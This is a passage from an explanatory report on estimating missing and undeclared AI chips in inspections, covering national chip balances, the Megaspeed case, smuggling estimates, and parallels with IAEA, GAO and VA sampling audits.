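The computer draws the sample only from the declared inventory, so inspectors can't select a chip at an undeclared site. The chip's inclusion probability is zero, and neither the estimate nor the upper limit accounts for it. Suppose the example country has another 50,000 chips in a warehouse that appears on no list. Inspectors could find all one million declared chips and correctly report that nothing on the list is missing. It is therefore safer for a smuggler to keep chips off the list than to remove them from declared sites.

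Site visits can reveal undeclared chips only in declared buildings. Inspectors look for them by reversing the usual check. They pick rack positions at random, read the serial numbers and look for those numbers on the list. If a medium site has 500 unlisted chips alongside its 10,000 listed ones, 300 such checks would find about 14 of them. To detect chips anywhere else, inspectors need records of how many chips the country should have.

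### The national balance

The number of undeclared chips should equal

chips produced + imported − exported − scrapped − declared.

This gap includes chips hidden in the country and chips that left it without an export record. (Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium.) The example country produces no AI chips of its own. With invented figures, its balance might look like this:

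| | Chips | Standard error | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 1,150,000 | 15,000 | Customs forms that give a server's value but not its chip count |
| Exported | 60,000 | 5,000 | Chips that leave inside other equipment |
| Scrapped | 40,000 | 8,000 | Failed chips that nobody recorded |
| Declared | 1,000,000 | 0 | Duplicate or invented serial numbers |
| Gap | 50,000 | 17,700 | |

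If the errors are independent, their variances add, which gives the standard error of 17,700. A 95% interval for the gap runs from about 15,000 to 85,000 chips. But these standard errors are less trustworthy than those from a random sample, because inspectors have to judge how good the customs records are, and one wrong assumption about the number of chips per server could shift the whole import figure.

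Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales gives an idea of how large such errors can be. It divides Nvidia's quarterly AI computing revenue among chip models and uses their average prices to estimate how many of each were sold. For sales through October 2025, it gives 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the totals at 4 million and 3 million, excluding China. The model was 7.5% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, though its combined total was off by only about 2%. A 7.5% error in the example country's imports would be about 86,000 chips, more than the whole gap.

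The balance could be off by a factor of two if one record counted dies, or pieces of silicon, and another counted finished chips. Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells because he was counting dies, and each finished chip contains two.

Chips smuggled into the country don't appear in the import records, so they make the gap look too small. Chips that arrived after the date of the declared inventory make it look too large, unless inspectors use the same cutoff date for all the records.

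### Adding the gap to the sample's estimate

Adding the sample's estimate of 2,000 missing declared chips to the balance's estimate of 50,000 undeclared chips gives a total of 52,000. The standard error of the total is √(17,700² + 1,080²), or about 17,750. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the balance, so checking every declared chip would hardly reduce the standard error.

To avoid double counting, inspectors must subtract the number of chips declared, not the number they believe are present. If they subtracted 998,000 instead of a million, the gap would be 52,000, and adding the 2,000 missing chips estimated from the sample would count them twice.

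Scrapped chips can cause the opposite error. Suppose owners have scrapped 5,000 chips that are still on the list. The balance subtracts these chips twice, once as scrapped and once as declared. If inspectors also accept the disposal records and don't count the chips as missing, the combined total is 5,000 too low. The scrap and export figures should therefore include only chips that are no longer on the list.

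A declared chip that someone has moved to a secret warehouse is correctly counted once. It contributes to the sample's estimate because it is missing from its listed site, and it doesn't affect the gap because it is both imported and declared. If inspectors later find the warehouse, they should compare its serial numbers with the list before treating all its contents as undeclared.

To set an upper limit on the total, inspectors again have to split the permitted error between chips on the list and chips off it. After a clean sample, allowing 2.5% for each gives limits of about 142,000 missing chips on the list and 85,000 off it, or 227,000 in total. The off-list limit is only as reliable as the assumptions about errors in the records.

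### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that it imported about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites, it cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

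Because this comparison uses the chips Nvidia found instead of a declared inventory, the 50,000 could include both chips missing from known sites and chips at sites Nvidia never visited. Adding a sample-based shortfall would then count some chips twice. The comparison also leaves out exports and scrap.

Timing could explain part of the difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that at least 17,544 chips arrived in November 2025 alone, according to Malaysian trade records. If the 136,000 includes these chips and they arrived after Nvidia's visits, they would account for about a third of the difference.

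Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. Nvidia had told US officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that. Megaspeed has denied any illegal deliveries, and Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

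Stanciuc reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found this count 50,000 too low. This discrepancy is separate from the one between imports and site visits, but just as large. Inspectors who used Nvidia's count for the import term could have missed a diversion of that size.

Contracts would be a poor substitute for import records. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal documents, reviewed by Reuters, that record $13.3 billion of deals. That is nearly three times the value of the known imports, but it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping agreements. Reuters couldn't establish which deals the parties had fulfilled, and the documents don't show any hardware reaching China.

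According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Its agents later searched the company's premises with Singaporean police to check what had happened to the chips, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that some of Megaspeed's equipment had still been in boxes and that Nvidia had met resistance when it tried to examine certain units. That was why Nvidia stopped supplying the company in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

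On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by US export rules now needs a license, which the department will deny by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that one occurred. The listing is therefore not evidence of how many chips are missing, if any.

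A full count might settle the question. Earlier that month, Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). For the census to be enough, the law firm would have to match the serial numbers it finds against sales and import records, because a count of the chips that Megaspeed chooses to present would leave the same gap as any other declared list. An outside inspector should also repeat some of the checks, since Megaspeed is paying for the census.

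Serial numbers could also help trace chips that turn up elsewhere. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reports that, according to filings, Nvidia Blackwell servers are at a site tied to Megaspeed's founder. Without serial numbers, it's impossible to tell whether Megaspeed imported them.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

Other researchers have estimated the number of smuggled chips without any declared inventory. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It concluded that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two routes:

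| | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion route starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say are missing or diverted. These allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, and almost 90% of that computing power comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI allows for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. For example, it assumes that between 0 and 50,000 chips were diverted in the Megaspeed case. It then scales up the total to include undetected smuggling.

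The resale route starts from the Chinese black market, where Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and puts a typical seller's annual sales at 204 to 12,000 chips. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, so it then adds an allowance for the rest.

Epoch AI assumes that every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two routes should give the same answer. It combines them by taking a weighted average of simulated results from each, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the interval because an extreme result from one route usually comes with a less extreme result from the other. The narrower interval is reasonable if the errors in the two routes are independent, but some of the same cases and assumptions may affect both.

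### Why the detection rate matters so much

For the diversion route, Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%, though a note in the same report gives the range as 10% to 60%. Epoch AI bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

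The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. A median of 530,000 H100 equivalents at a 25% detection rate implies that roughly 130,000 were detected and actually reached China. With the same evidence, the total would be 1.3 million at a 10% detection rate and about 165,000 at an 80% rate. That range spans nearly the whole diversion interval. Epoch AI acknowledges that undetected smuggling is the biggest source of uncertainty on this route and that the evidence isn't good enough to choose confidently between 10% and 80%.

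The calculation resembles the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which also divides what inspectors find by the chance of finding it. But inspectors set a chip's selection probability of 0.006 themselves before the draw, while a 25% detection rate is a judgment about other people's investigations. Visiting more sites makes the inspectors' estimate more precise, but more prosecutions may not do the same for the estimate of total smuggling, because they could mean either that smuggling has increased or that investigators have become better at finding it.

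The detection rate also probably varies from case to case. A scheme worth billions of dollars may attract more attention than a suitcase of chips, and different investigators look in different places. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, while the Super Micro case alone involves $2.5 billion of servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, partly because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records.

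*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives the main earlier estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulates smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and through cloud companies that serve as fronts for larger orders. For the same year, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 66,000 to 440,000. The two estimates are much closer than the headline figures of 140,000 and 660,000 suggest, because the 660,000 figure covers two years and counts computing power instead of chips.

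This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's, including the number of sellers in 2024 and the range of chips each one sold. If those assumptions are wrong, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Newer claims are higher. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported that analysts believed smugglers had moved up to 1.5 million Nvidia chips to China.

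Inspectors shouldn't add any of these figures to a national total, because a chip smuggled from the example country to China is already either missing from a declared site or part of the gap in the balance.

### Drawing a sample from sales records

Inspectors could give many undeclared chips a known chance of selection by using a second list. Suppose manufacturers provide sales records with the serial numbers of all 1,150,000 chips delivered to the example country, and a computer compares them with the declared inventory. If every declared chip is in the sales records, 150,000 serial numbers have no match in the inventory. These belong to the 60,000 exported, 40,000 scrapped and 50,000 unexplained chips.

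Inspectors don't yet know which of the 150,000 undeclared chips were exported or scrapped and which are missing, so they draw 300 at random and try to trace them. Each chip has a 0.002 chance of selection. If inspectors find acceptable export or scrap records for 200 and no explanation for the other 100, they estimate that 50,000 undeclared chips are unaccounted for (100 ÷ 0.002). The standard error is about 4,100, compared with 17,700 for the balance, because inspectors no longer need national totals for exports and scrap.

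Compiling the sales list would be the hard part. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through partners such as distributors and server builders, and that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers. The list would also omit smuggled imports that the manufacturer thought it had sold to another country.

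### What Fleet Intelligence could add

Nvidia's monitoring software could reveal some chips that aren't on a declared list. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips and already monitors more than 100,000 of them. That is less than 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia says it had sold outside China by October 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

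If Nvidia shared the reports, inspectors could compare the serial numbers with the declared inventory. A chip that reports from the country but isn't in the inventory is undeclared, and inspectors could use its location to see roughly where to look for an undeclared site. If they found 30,000 such chips in the example country, those would be part of the estimated 50,000 missing chips, so adding them to the gap would count them twice.

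Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell which of several data centers in a city holds the chip. It may not distinguish Singapore from the nearest Malaysian data centers, so a chip could move from one country's inventory to the other's without a clear change in its reported location.

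Many missing chips wouldn't send reports. Chips in boxes can't run the software, and smugglers have a strong reason to remove it. The requirement covers only neoclouds, so it leaves out companies and governments that run chips for their own use. It also leaves out chips from other manufacturers. According to Converge Digest, the tool supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but cryptographic attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Reports from H100s, which are Hopper chips, therefore offer weaker proof of identity, and older chips such as the A100 aren't covered.

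A chip that doesn't report may be missing, but it may also be broken, in storage or offline. Inspectors could treat the chips in Nvidia's sales records that don't report as a separate class, draw some of their serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. They should also check some of the chips that do report, especially H100s, in case someone has faked their identities.

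## How other inspectorates have estimated totals from samples

The example country's inspectors estimated that 52,000 chips were missing by adding 2,000 from their sample to a 50,000-chip gap in the national records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long combined records and samples in a similar way. US auditors have also used samples to estimate how many weapons and computers the government has lost track of, and how much it has overpaid on medical claims. These cases differ from a chip inspection mainly in whether anyone is trying to hide the losses and whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate them.

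### Checking an owner's accounts

A nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material much as a bank keeps accounts of its money. If it finds less than it should have according to its books, the difference is its material unaccounted for. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the formula:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 190 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 47 kg and reports a closing stock of 200 kg. It then has 3 kg unaccounted for.

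If a plant handles only countable items, the result should be zero, and the Department of Energy treats anything else as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. A plant that processes material in bulk should expect some difference because its measurements are never exact, so the missing 3 kg might be only measurement error.

The plant could also hide a theft by overstating its closing stock, so IAEA inspectors measure some of the items themselves. According to *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016), the agency evaluates a plant's accounts together with paired measurements, usually the operator's and its own. From these pairs, inspectors can calculate the difference statistic, D, which scales their discrepancies up to a whole stratum, or group of similar items:

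D = N × (sum of declared minus measured amounts) ÷ n,

where N is the number of items in the stratum and n is the number checked. Suppose the closing stock is in 200 cans, and inspectors find that 63 of them hold 1.6 kg less in total than the plant declared. D is then 200 × 1.6 ÷ 63, or about 5 kg. If the closing stock is really 5 kg smaller than the plant reported, the total missing is 3 + 5 = 8 kg.

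The difference statistic, D, is another case of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, with each can's shortfall as its score and N ÷ n as its weight. In the example country, the gap of 50,000 chips corresponds to the material unaccounted for, and the 2,000 chips estimated from the sample correspond to D.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in that they can be counted exactly, while even an honest operator can't weigh a plant's powders and liquids perfectly. The uncertainty in the example country's balance comes entirely from poor records.

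### How large a sample the IAEA takes

The IAEA sets its goals using the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material a country would need to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the plant in the example is missing exactly one significant quantity.

As Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain, the IAEA measures a sample's performance by its chance of including at least one defective item if there are enough of them to add up to a significant quantity. Let d be the number of items that the operator would have to empty to get that much, and β the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are willing to accept. The sample size is

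n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

As with the clean samples earlier, the chance that a random sample misses all d emptied items is about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β gives the formula.

If each of the 200 cans is supposed to hold 1 kg, an operator has to empty eight of them to get a significant quantity. For a 5% chance of missing all eight, the sample size n is 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)), or 63 cans after rounding up. The exact hypergeometric calculation gives 62.

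The formula also tells inspectors how to divide their effort among strata. Suppose each item in a stratum holds an amount x, and the significant quantity is S. Then d is S ÷ x, and inspectors leave a share β^(x/S) of the items unchecked. An operator who empties m of these items escapes with a chance of about β^(mx/S), where mx is the amount taken. If the operator takes material from several strata, the chances multiply, and the overall chance of escape is

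β^(total amount taken ÷ S).

So the operator gains nothing by choosing one stratum over another. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, calls this a valuable feature of a related method for more exact measurements.

The same rule works for chips if inspectors treat each data center as an item that its owner might empty. Suppose the significant quantity is CNAS's threshold of 10,000 chips. An owner could divert that many by emptying one medium site or ten small ones. To keep the chance of missing the diversion to 5%, inspectors need to visit all ten large sites, 38 of the 40 medium ones and 26 of the 100 small ones. The total is 74 sites, the same as in the earlier worst-case calculation.

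A significant quantity is harder to choose for chips than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, if at all, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run depends on how fast the chips are and how efficient training methods have become. The choice strongly affects how many chips inspectors must check. If the goal were to detect 16 missing chips, based on the limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would need to check about 171,000 of the million on the list, even if they drew the chips individually.

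The formula also assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is rarely exactly true. When amounts vary, an operator could reach the significant quantity with fewer items by emptying the fullest ones. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a similar strategy, in which the operator takes everything from as few items as possible.

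Suppose the medium sites in the example country hold 10,000 chips on average, but two of them hold 15,000 each. To catch a diversion of 30,000 chips, inspectors using the formula would assume that the owner has to empty three sites, and would make 26 visits. But an owner who emptied the two largest sites would have about a 12% chance of going undetected. Inspectors can avoid this by dividing the significant quantity by the number of chips at the largest site instead of the average, which raises the number of visits to 32.

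Nuclear inspection is the case here most like a chip inspection, because inspectors assume that an adversary may have falsified the records. The sample-size formula only gives the chance of detecting a diversion, so inspectors need the difference statistic to estimate how much is missing.

### Weapons drawn from lists of serial numbers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has estimated how many weapons the military lost track of in Afghanistan. GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2009) covers 242,203 rifles, pistols and other weapons that the United States bought and shipped for Afghan forces between December 2004 and June 2008. The military could give GAO serial numbers for only 195,671 of them.

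GAO drew 245 weapon serial numbers at random, 96 from electronic lists and 149 from paper ones. In Afghanistan, its auditors looked for each weapon, or for a record that the US command had issued it to an Afghan unit or disposed of it. They estimated that the command had no record of where 41,000 weapons were or what had happened to them, with a 95% interval of 31,000 to 51,000.

Security restrictions kept the auditors near Kabul, where they visited two central depots and one army unit. The estimate still generalizes beyond those places because the auditors sampled weapons rather than sites, and every weapon with a recorded serial number had a known chance of selection, wherever it was.

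The estimate doesn't cover the other 46,532 weapons, because they had no recorded serial numbers for auditors to sample. GAO added them to the 41,000 to get its total of about 87,000 weapons without complete records, or 36% of those shipped. That total excludes about 135,000 weapons donated by other countries, for which the command had no reliable records.

A weapon isn't necessarily lost because it has no record, and a record doesn't prove that the weapon is still with the unit that received it. GAO counted a rifle as accounted for if the command had recorded giving it to a police unit, even though contractors had reported that some police officers were allegedly selling their weapons. Chip inspectors would have the same problem if they accepted a sales record as an explanation without checking that the buyer still had the chip.

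### Equipment at randomly chosen hospitals

The closest match to a two-stage chip inspection is an audit by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. VA OIG's *Improved Oversight of VHA's Nonexpendable Equipment Is Needed* (2025) starts from a list of 2,121,907 pieces of equipment, such as microscopes, computers and exam tables. The auditors picked eight medical facilities at random, then randomly sampled items at each, 267 in all.

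At least 94 of these items were not in their listed locations. The auditors found 58 elsewhere in the facility and accepted paperwork showing that staff had turned in another 15 since the date of the list. That left 21 unaccounted for. If the auditors had counted every item that was not in its listed location, they would have reported more than four times as many discrepancies, so the number depends heavily on the search and on the explanations that inspectors accept.

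After weighting, the 21 items gave an estimate of 192,498 items missing nationwide, or about 9% of the list. VA OIG considered this too uncertain to use as its main finding, so it reported the lower end of a one-sided 90% interval, "at least 75,500 items".

The published margins imply a standard error of about 90,000 items. If the auditors had drawn 267 items directly from the national list, the standard error would have been about 37,000. The design effect is therefore about 5.8, so the 267 checks gave only as much precision as about 46 independent ones. Some precision was lost to unequal weights within facilities, but much of the loss probably comes from visiting only eight of them. GAO's weapons sample had no such loss, since its margin of 10,000 is almost exactly what 245 independent draws would give.

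Even 90,000 may be too low. VA OIG sorted its facilities by complexity and selected them systematically, which rules out an unbiased estimate of the variance, as an earlier section explained. The margins also match a t-distribution with about 43 degrees of freedom, but eight facilities from a single list would normally give only seven. With seven, the lower limit would fall from 75,500 to about 65,000.

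A chip inspectorate would be more interested in the upper limit, which VA OIG doesn't report. With the same standard error and 43 degrees of freedom, the 95% upper limit is about 343,000 missing items, or 16% of the list. That is more than four times the "at least 75,500" that VA OIG reported.

VA OIG describes the 75,500 items as 5% of the total, but 75,500 is only 3.6% of 2.1 million. It probably estimated the share separately, as a ratio like the Hájek estimator, which would have a smaller relative margin of error and so a higher lower limit. Inspectors who report both a number and a percentage should explain why the two don't match, or readers will think that one of them is a mistake.

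VA OIG also drew backup items to replace any sampled items its auditors decided were out of scope. Replacing items does no harm if whether an item is in scope is unrelated to whether it is missing. Chip inspectors should write down the grounds for replacement in advance, because an owner would have an incentive to argue that a missing chip was out of scope.

Because the facilities were a random sample, the estimate applies to the whole country. The audit also resembles a chip inspection because it covered countable items with serial numbers and used a list that existed before the visits. The main difference is that nobody was scheming to deceive the auditors. Hospital staff helped them search, and some carelessness in tracking items probably exists at every facility. Smugglers might instead empty a single data center, which eight visits could easily miss.

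### Computers at hand-picked sites

GAO's earlier study of VA's computer equipment shows what happens when auditors choose the sites themselves. For GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2007), auditors drew random samples from the equipment lists of three medical centers and VA's headquarters, and looked for each item:

| | Items on the list | Missing in the sample | Estimated share missing | 95% interval |
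|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 8,728 | 44 | 28% | 21% to 35% |
| Indianapolis | 7,614 | 9 | 6% | 2% to 13% |
| San Diego | 11,604 | 17 | 10% | 5% to 17% |
| Headquarters | 25,353 | 53 | 11% | 8% to 15% |

The headquarters figure shows why weights matter. According to GAO, the auditors sampled 344 items there, and 53 of them, or 15%, were missing. But they had sampled some offices much more heavily than others, and weighting to correct for this lowered the estimate to 11%.

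GAO points out that these results don't generalize beyond the four sites. It chose the Washington medical center because a 2004 audit had found the most serious problems there. The intervals are valid for each site's own list, but averaging the four shares wouldn't give a national rate, because other sites had no chance of selection.

They don't even cover all the equipment at the four sites, because staff had bought some computers with government purchase cards and never put them on the list. These computers are the equivalent of undeclared chips.

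Multiplying each share by the size of its list still gives nearly 7,000 missing items, while the four sites had reported just over 2,400 from their own counts. San Diego was only then starting to count equipment worth less than $5,000. VA also did a department-wide count in 2007, and GAO later reported that, as of May 2008, VA could not locate about 62,800 items. A full count has no sampling error, but VA was counting its own equipment, which would be a serious weakness if the owner were a suspected smuggler.

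More recent audits have also covered only a few facilities. In one, VA OIG (2026) estimated that at least 1,100 of 21,800 items were missing at three facilities. In another, VA OIG (2026) estimated that at least 1,100 items, or 6%, were missing at the three facilities it visited. Chip inspectors who follow tips to suspicious data centers could make similar estimates for each site, but they would need a separate random sample of the other sites to estimate a national total.

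### Claiming the lower limit of an overpayment

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, pays more claims than anyone could review, so the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services often reviews a random sample of a provider's claims and estimates the total overpaid. To be cautious, it generally recommends that the provider repay only the lower limit of a two-sided 90% confidence interval. In principle, this limit exceeds the true overpayment in 5% of samples.

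Cohen and Naus (2007), in *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims*, give the formulas for a similar audit of private insurance. Auditors sort claims into strata by dollar amount and draw a random sample from each. The simplest of their three estimates, the difference estimator, is

total overpaid = the sum of (number of claims in the stratum × average overpayment in the sample) over the strata.

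The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval is this estimate minus 1.645 standard errors.

Suppose a hospital has submitted 10,000 claims, and auditors review 100 of them. The average overpayment is $60, with a standard deviation of $300, because most claims are correct and a few are badly wrong. The estimated total is $600,000 and its standard error is about $298,000, so the auditors would claim about $109,000. With the same average and standard deviation from 400 claims, they would claim about $358,000. A smaller sample makes the estimate less certain, so the government recovers less money from the hospital.

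Cohen and Naus designed their plan with lawsuits in mind. They note that an agency would prefer a sample with expensive claims, which can contain larger overpayments, while its opponent would prefer cheap ones. They therefore choose sample sizes that make the average claim in each stratum's sample likely to be close to the stratum's average. They also review all extremely large claims separately, much as the example country's inspectors visit every large site.

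Cohen and Naus suggest that auditors could calculate several estimates and that the two sides might compromise if these disagree. This would suit chip inspectors less well, because it would encourage each side in a dispute over missing chips to argue for whichever formula helped it most. Cohen and Naus count an underpaid claim as zero instead of subtracting the underpayment from the overpayments. A provider might object, but the equivalent rule is clearly right for chips, because an extra, unlisted chip in a rack doesn't make up for a listed one that has disappeared.

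Home health agencies challenged extrapolation in *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan*, arguing that Medicare had to review their claims individually and could not demand repayment based on a sample. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1991. Providers can still dispute the auditors' decisions on the sampled claims. They can also challenge the statistics, for instance by arguing that the list of claims was incomplete, the draw was not random or the sample was too small. The usual answer to the objection about sample size is that a small sample already lowers the amount claimed.

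Chip inspectors should expect similar challenges. They could answer them much better if they had kept the dated list, the program that drew the sample and its random starting number, because the owner's statistician could then reproduce the sample.

Inspectors who want to rule out a large diversion need an upper limit on the number of missing chips, and that limit rises as the sample shrinks. Financial auditors also use an upper limit, the Stringer bound, to show that errors are tolerably small. The argument that a small sample favors the owner holds for a lower limit, so it doesn't apply here. An honest owner has a reason to want more visits, because a small sample leaves the owner under suspicion.

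The health auditors' formula is also much safer for a lower limit than for an upper one, because it gives a Wald interval, which tends to be too low when losses are rare. For the example country, the lower limit is about 230 missing chips, which a prosecutor could use with some confidence.

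## Stating the estimate and the limit

The auditors who looked for missing equipment at veterans' hospitals published only a lower limit. Chip inspectors should publish an upper limit as well, because some readers will want to accuse the country and others will want reassurance. Their statement also has to name the chips it covers, the date of the inspection, the confidence level, what it assumes about how the missing chips are spread, and how reliable it takes the checks to be. With invented dates, a statement about the round that found 12 chips missing might read:

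> Between March 8 and 12, 2027, inspectors looked for 6,000 of the 1,000,000 AI chips on the country's declared list of March 1. They visited the ten largest of its 150 sites and ten others that a computer picked at random. They could not account for 12 chips. An annex lists the serial numbers. We estimate that about 2,000 chips on the list were missing. We are 95% confident that at least 100 were missing and, separately, 95% confident that no more than 196,000 were. Each limit comes from a method that gives a wrong limit for at most 5% of the possible random samples, however the missing chips are spread among the sites. We assume that the 12 chips are really missing and that inspectors would have noticed any others missing from the 6,000. The figures exclude chips that were never on the list.

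The upper limit is Hoeffding's bound, and the lower limit is a twentieth of the estimate. The estimate is right on average and can't be negative, so it exceeds 20 times the true total in less than 5% of draws. If it did so more often, its average would be above the true total. The normal approximation gives a higher lower limit, about 230, but it relies on a standard error that inspectors calculated from only a few sites. A prosecutor who expects a hostile statistician in court would be safer with 100.

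A minister may complain that a range of 100 to 196,000 missing chips is useless. Inspectors can add that the upper limit would be about 5,400 if the unvisited sites resemble the visited ones, as long as they state the number and the condition in the same sentence.

### After a clean round

If inspectors find every chip they look for, the statement might read:

> Between March 8 and 12, 2027, we looked for 6,000 of the 1,000,000 AI chips on the country's declared list of March 1, and found them all. We visited the ten largest of its 150 sites and ten others that a computer picked at random. We found no evidence that any chips were missing, but we did not visit the other 130 sites. At 95% confidence, no more than 120,000 chips on the list were missing. If more had been missing, we would have had less than a 5% chance of finding every chip we looked for, however the missing ones were spread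 among the sites. This limit assumes that we would have recognized an emptied site every time. If we would fail to recognize an emptied site 30% of the time, the limit would be 176,000. These figures do not cover chips that were never on the list.

The dates matter because an owner could remove chips on March 13 without making any of this untrue.

Inspectors should also publish the limits that follow from stronger assumptions, which an earlier section derived:

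| Assumption about losses | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Share of the list | What could make the limit too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site has lost the same share of its chips | 500 | 0.05% | Losses concentrated at some sites |
| No site has lost more than 10% of its chips | 12,000 | 1.2% | One site with a bigger loss |
| None | 120,000 | 12% | Only checks that give the wrong answer |

If a spokesperson has room for only one of these limits, it should be 120,000, because the other two mean little without their assumptions.

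### Lower limits for accusations, upper limits for assurances

An accusation that chips are missing should rest on the lower limit, so that it still holds if the sample happened to include unusually many missing chips. Assuring people that few are missing requires the upper limit, in case the sample happened to miss most of them.

People with a case to make will be tempted to present a limit as the estimate. After the round with 12 missing chips, a hostile government could announce that up to 196,000 are gone, and a friendly one could reply that inspectors had confirmed barely 100. But an upper limit is not evidence that any chips are missing, because even when inspectors find none missing, the upper limit is still 120,000 and the lower limit is zero.

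Fallon Health Weinberg, a US health insurer, already follows the rule for accusations by demanding repayment only of the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval. Medicare's auditors use a two-sided 90% interval, which is more cautious. With the normal approximation, the example country's lower limit would be about 620 missing chips by the insurer's rule and 230 by the auditors' rule. Both could be called a "90%" limit, so inspectors should say whether theirs is one-sided.

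Even the lower limit is for missing chips, whether or not they were smuggled, and it doesn't show who took them. In court, the 12 serial numbers in the annex would probably be stronger evidence than any national figure.

Many rounds will support neither an accusation of a large diversion nor a useful assurance. In these cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts, and then investigate the suspicious sites more closely. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can ask for more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases it can demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI clusters in the meantime. Any more missing chips found this way add to the confirmed total, but they shouldn't be given a weight of 167 in the national estimate, because the computer didn't pick them at random.

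### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of compliance

A country could have diverted 50,000 chips and still be well within the limit of 120,000. This is one reason "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% chance that the country is complying, though many readers will take it that way.

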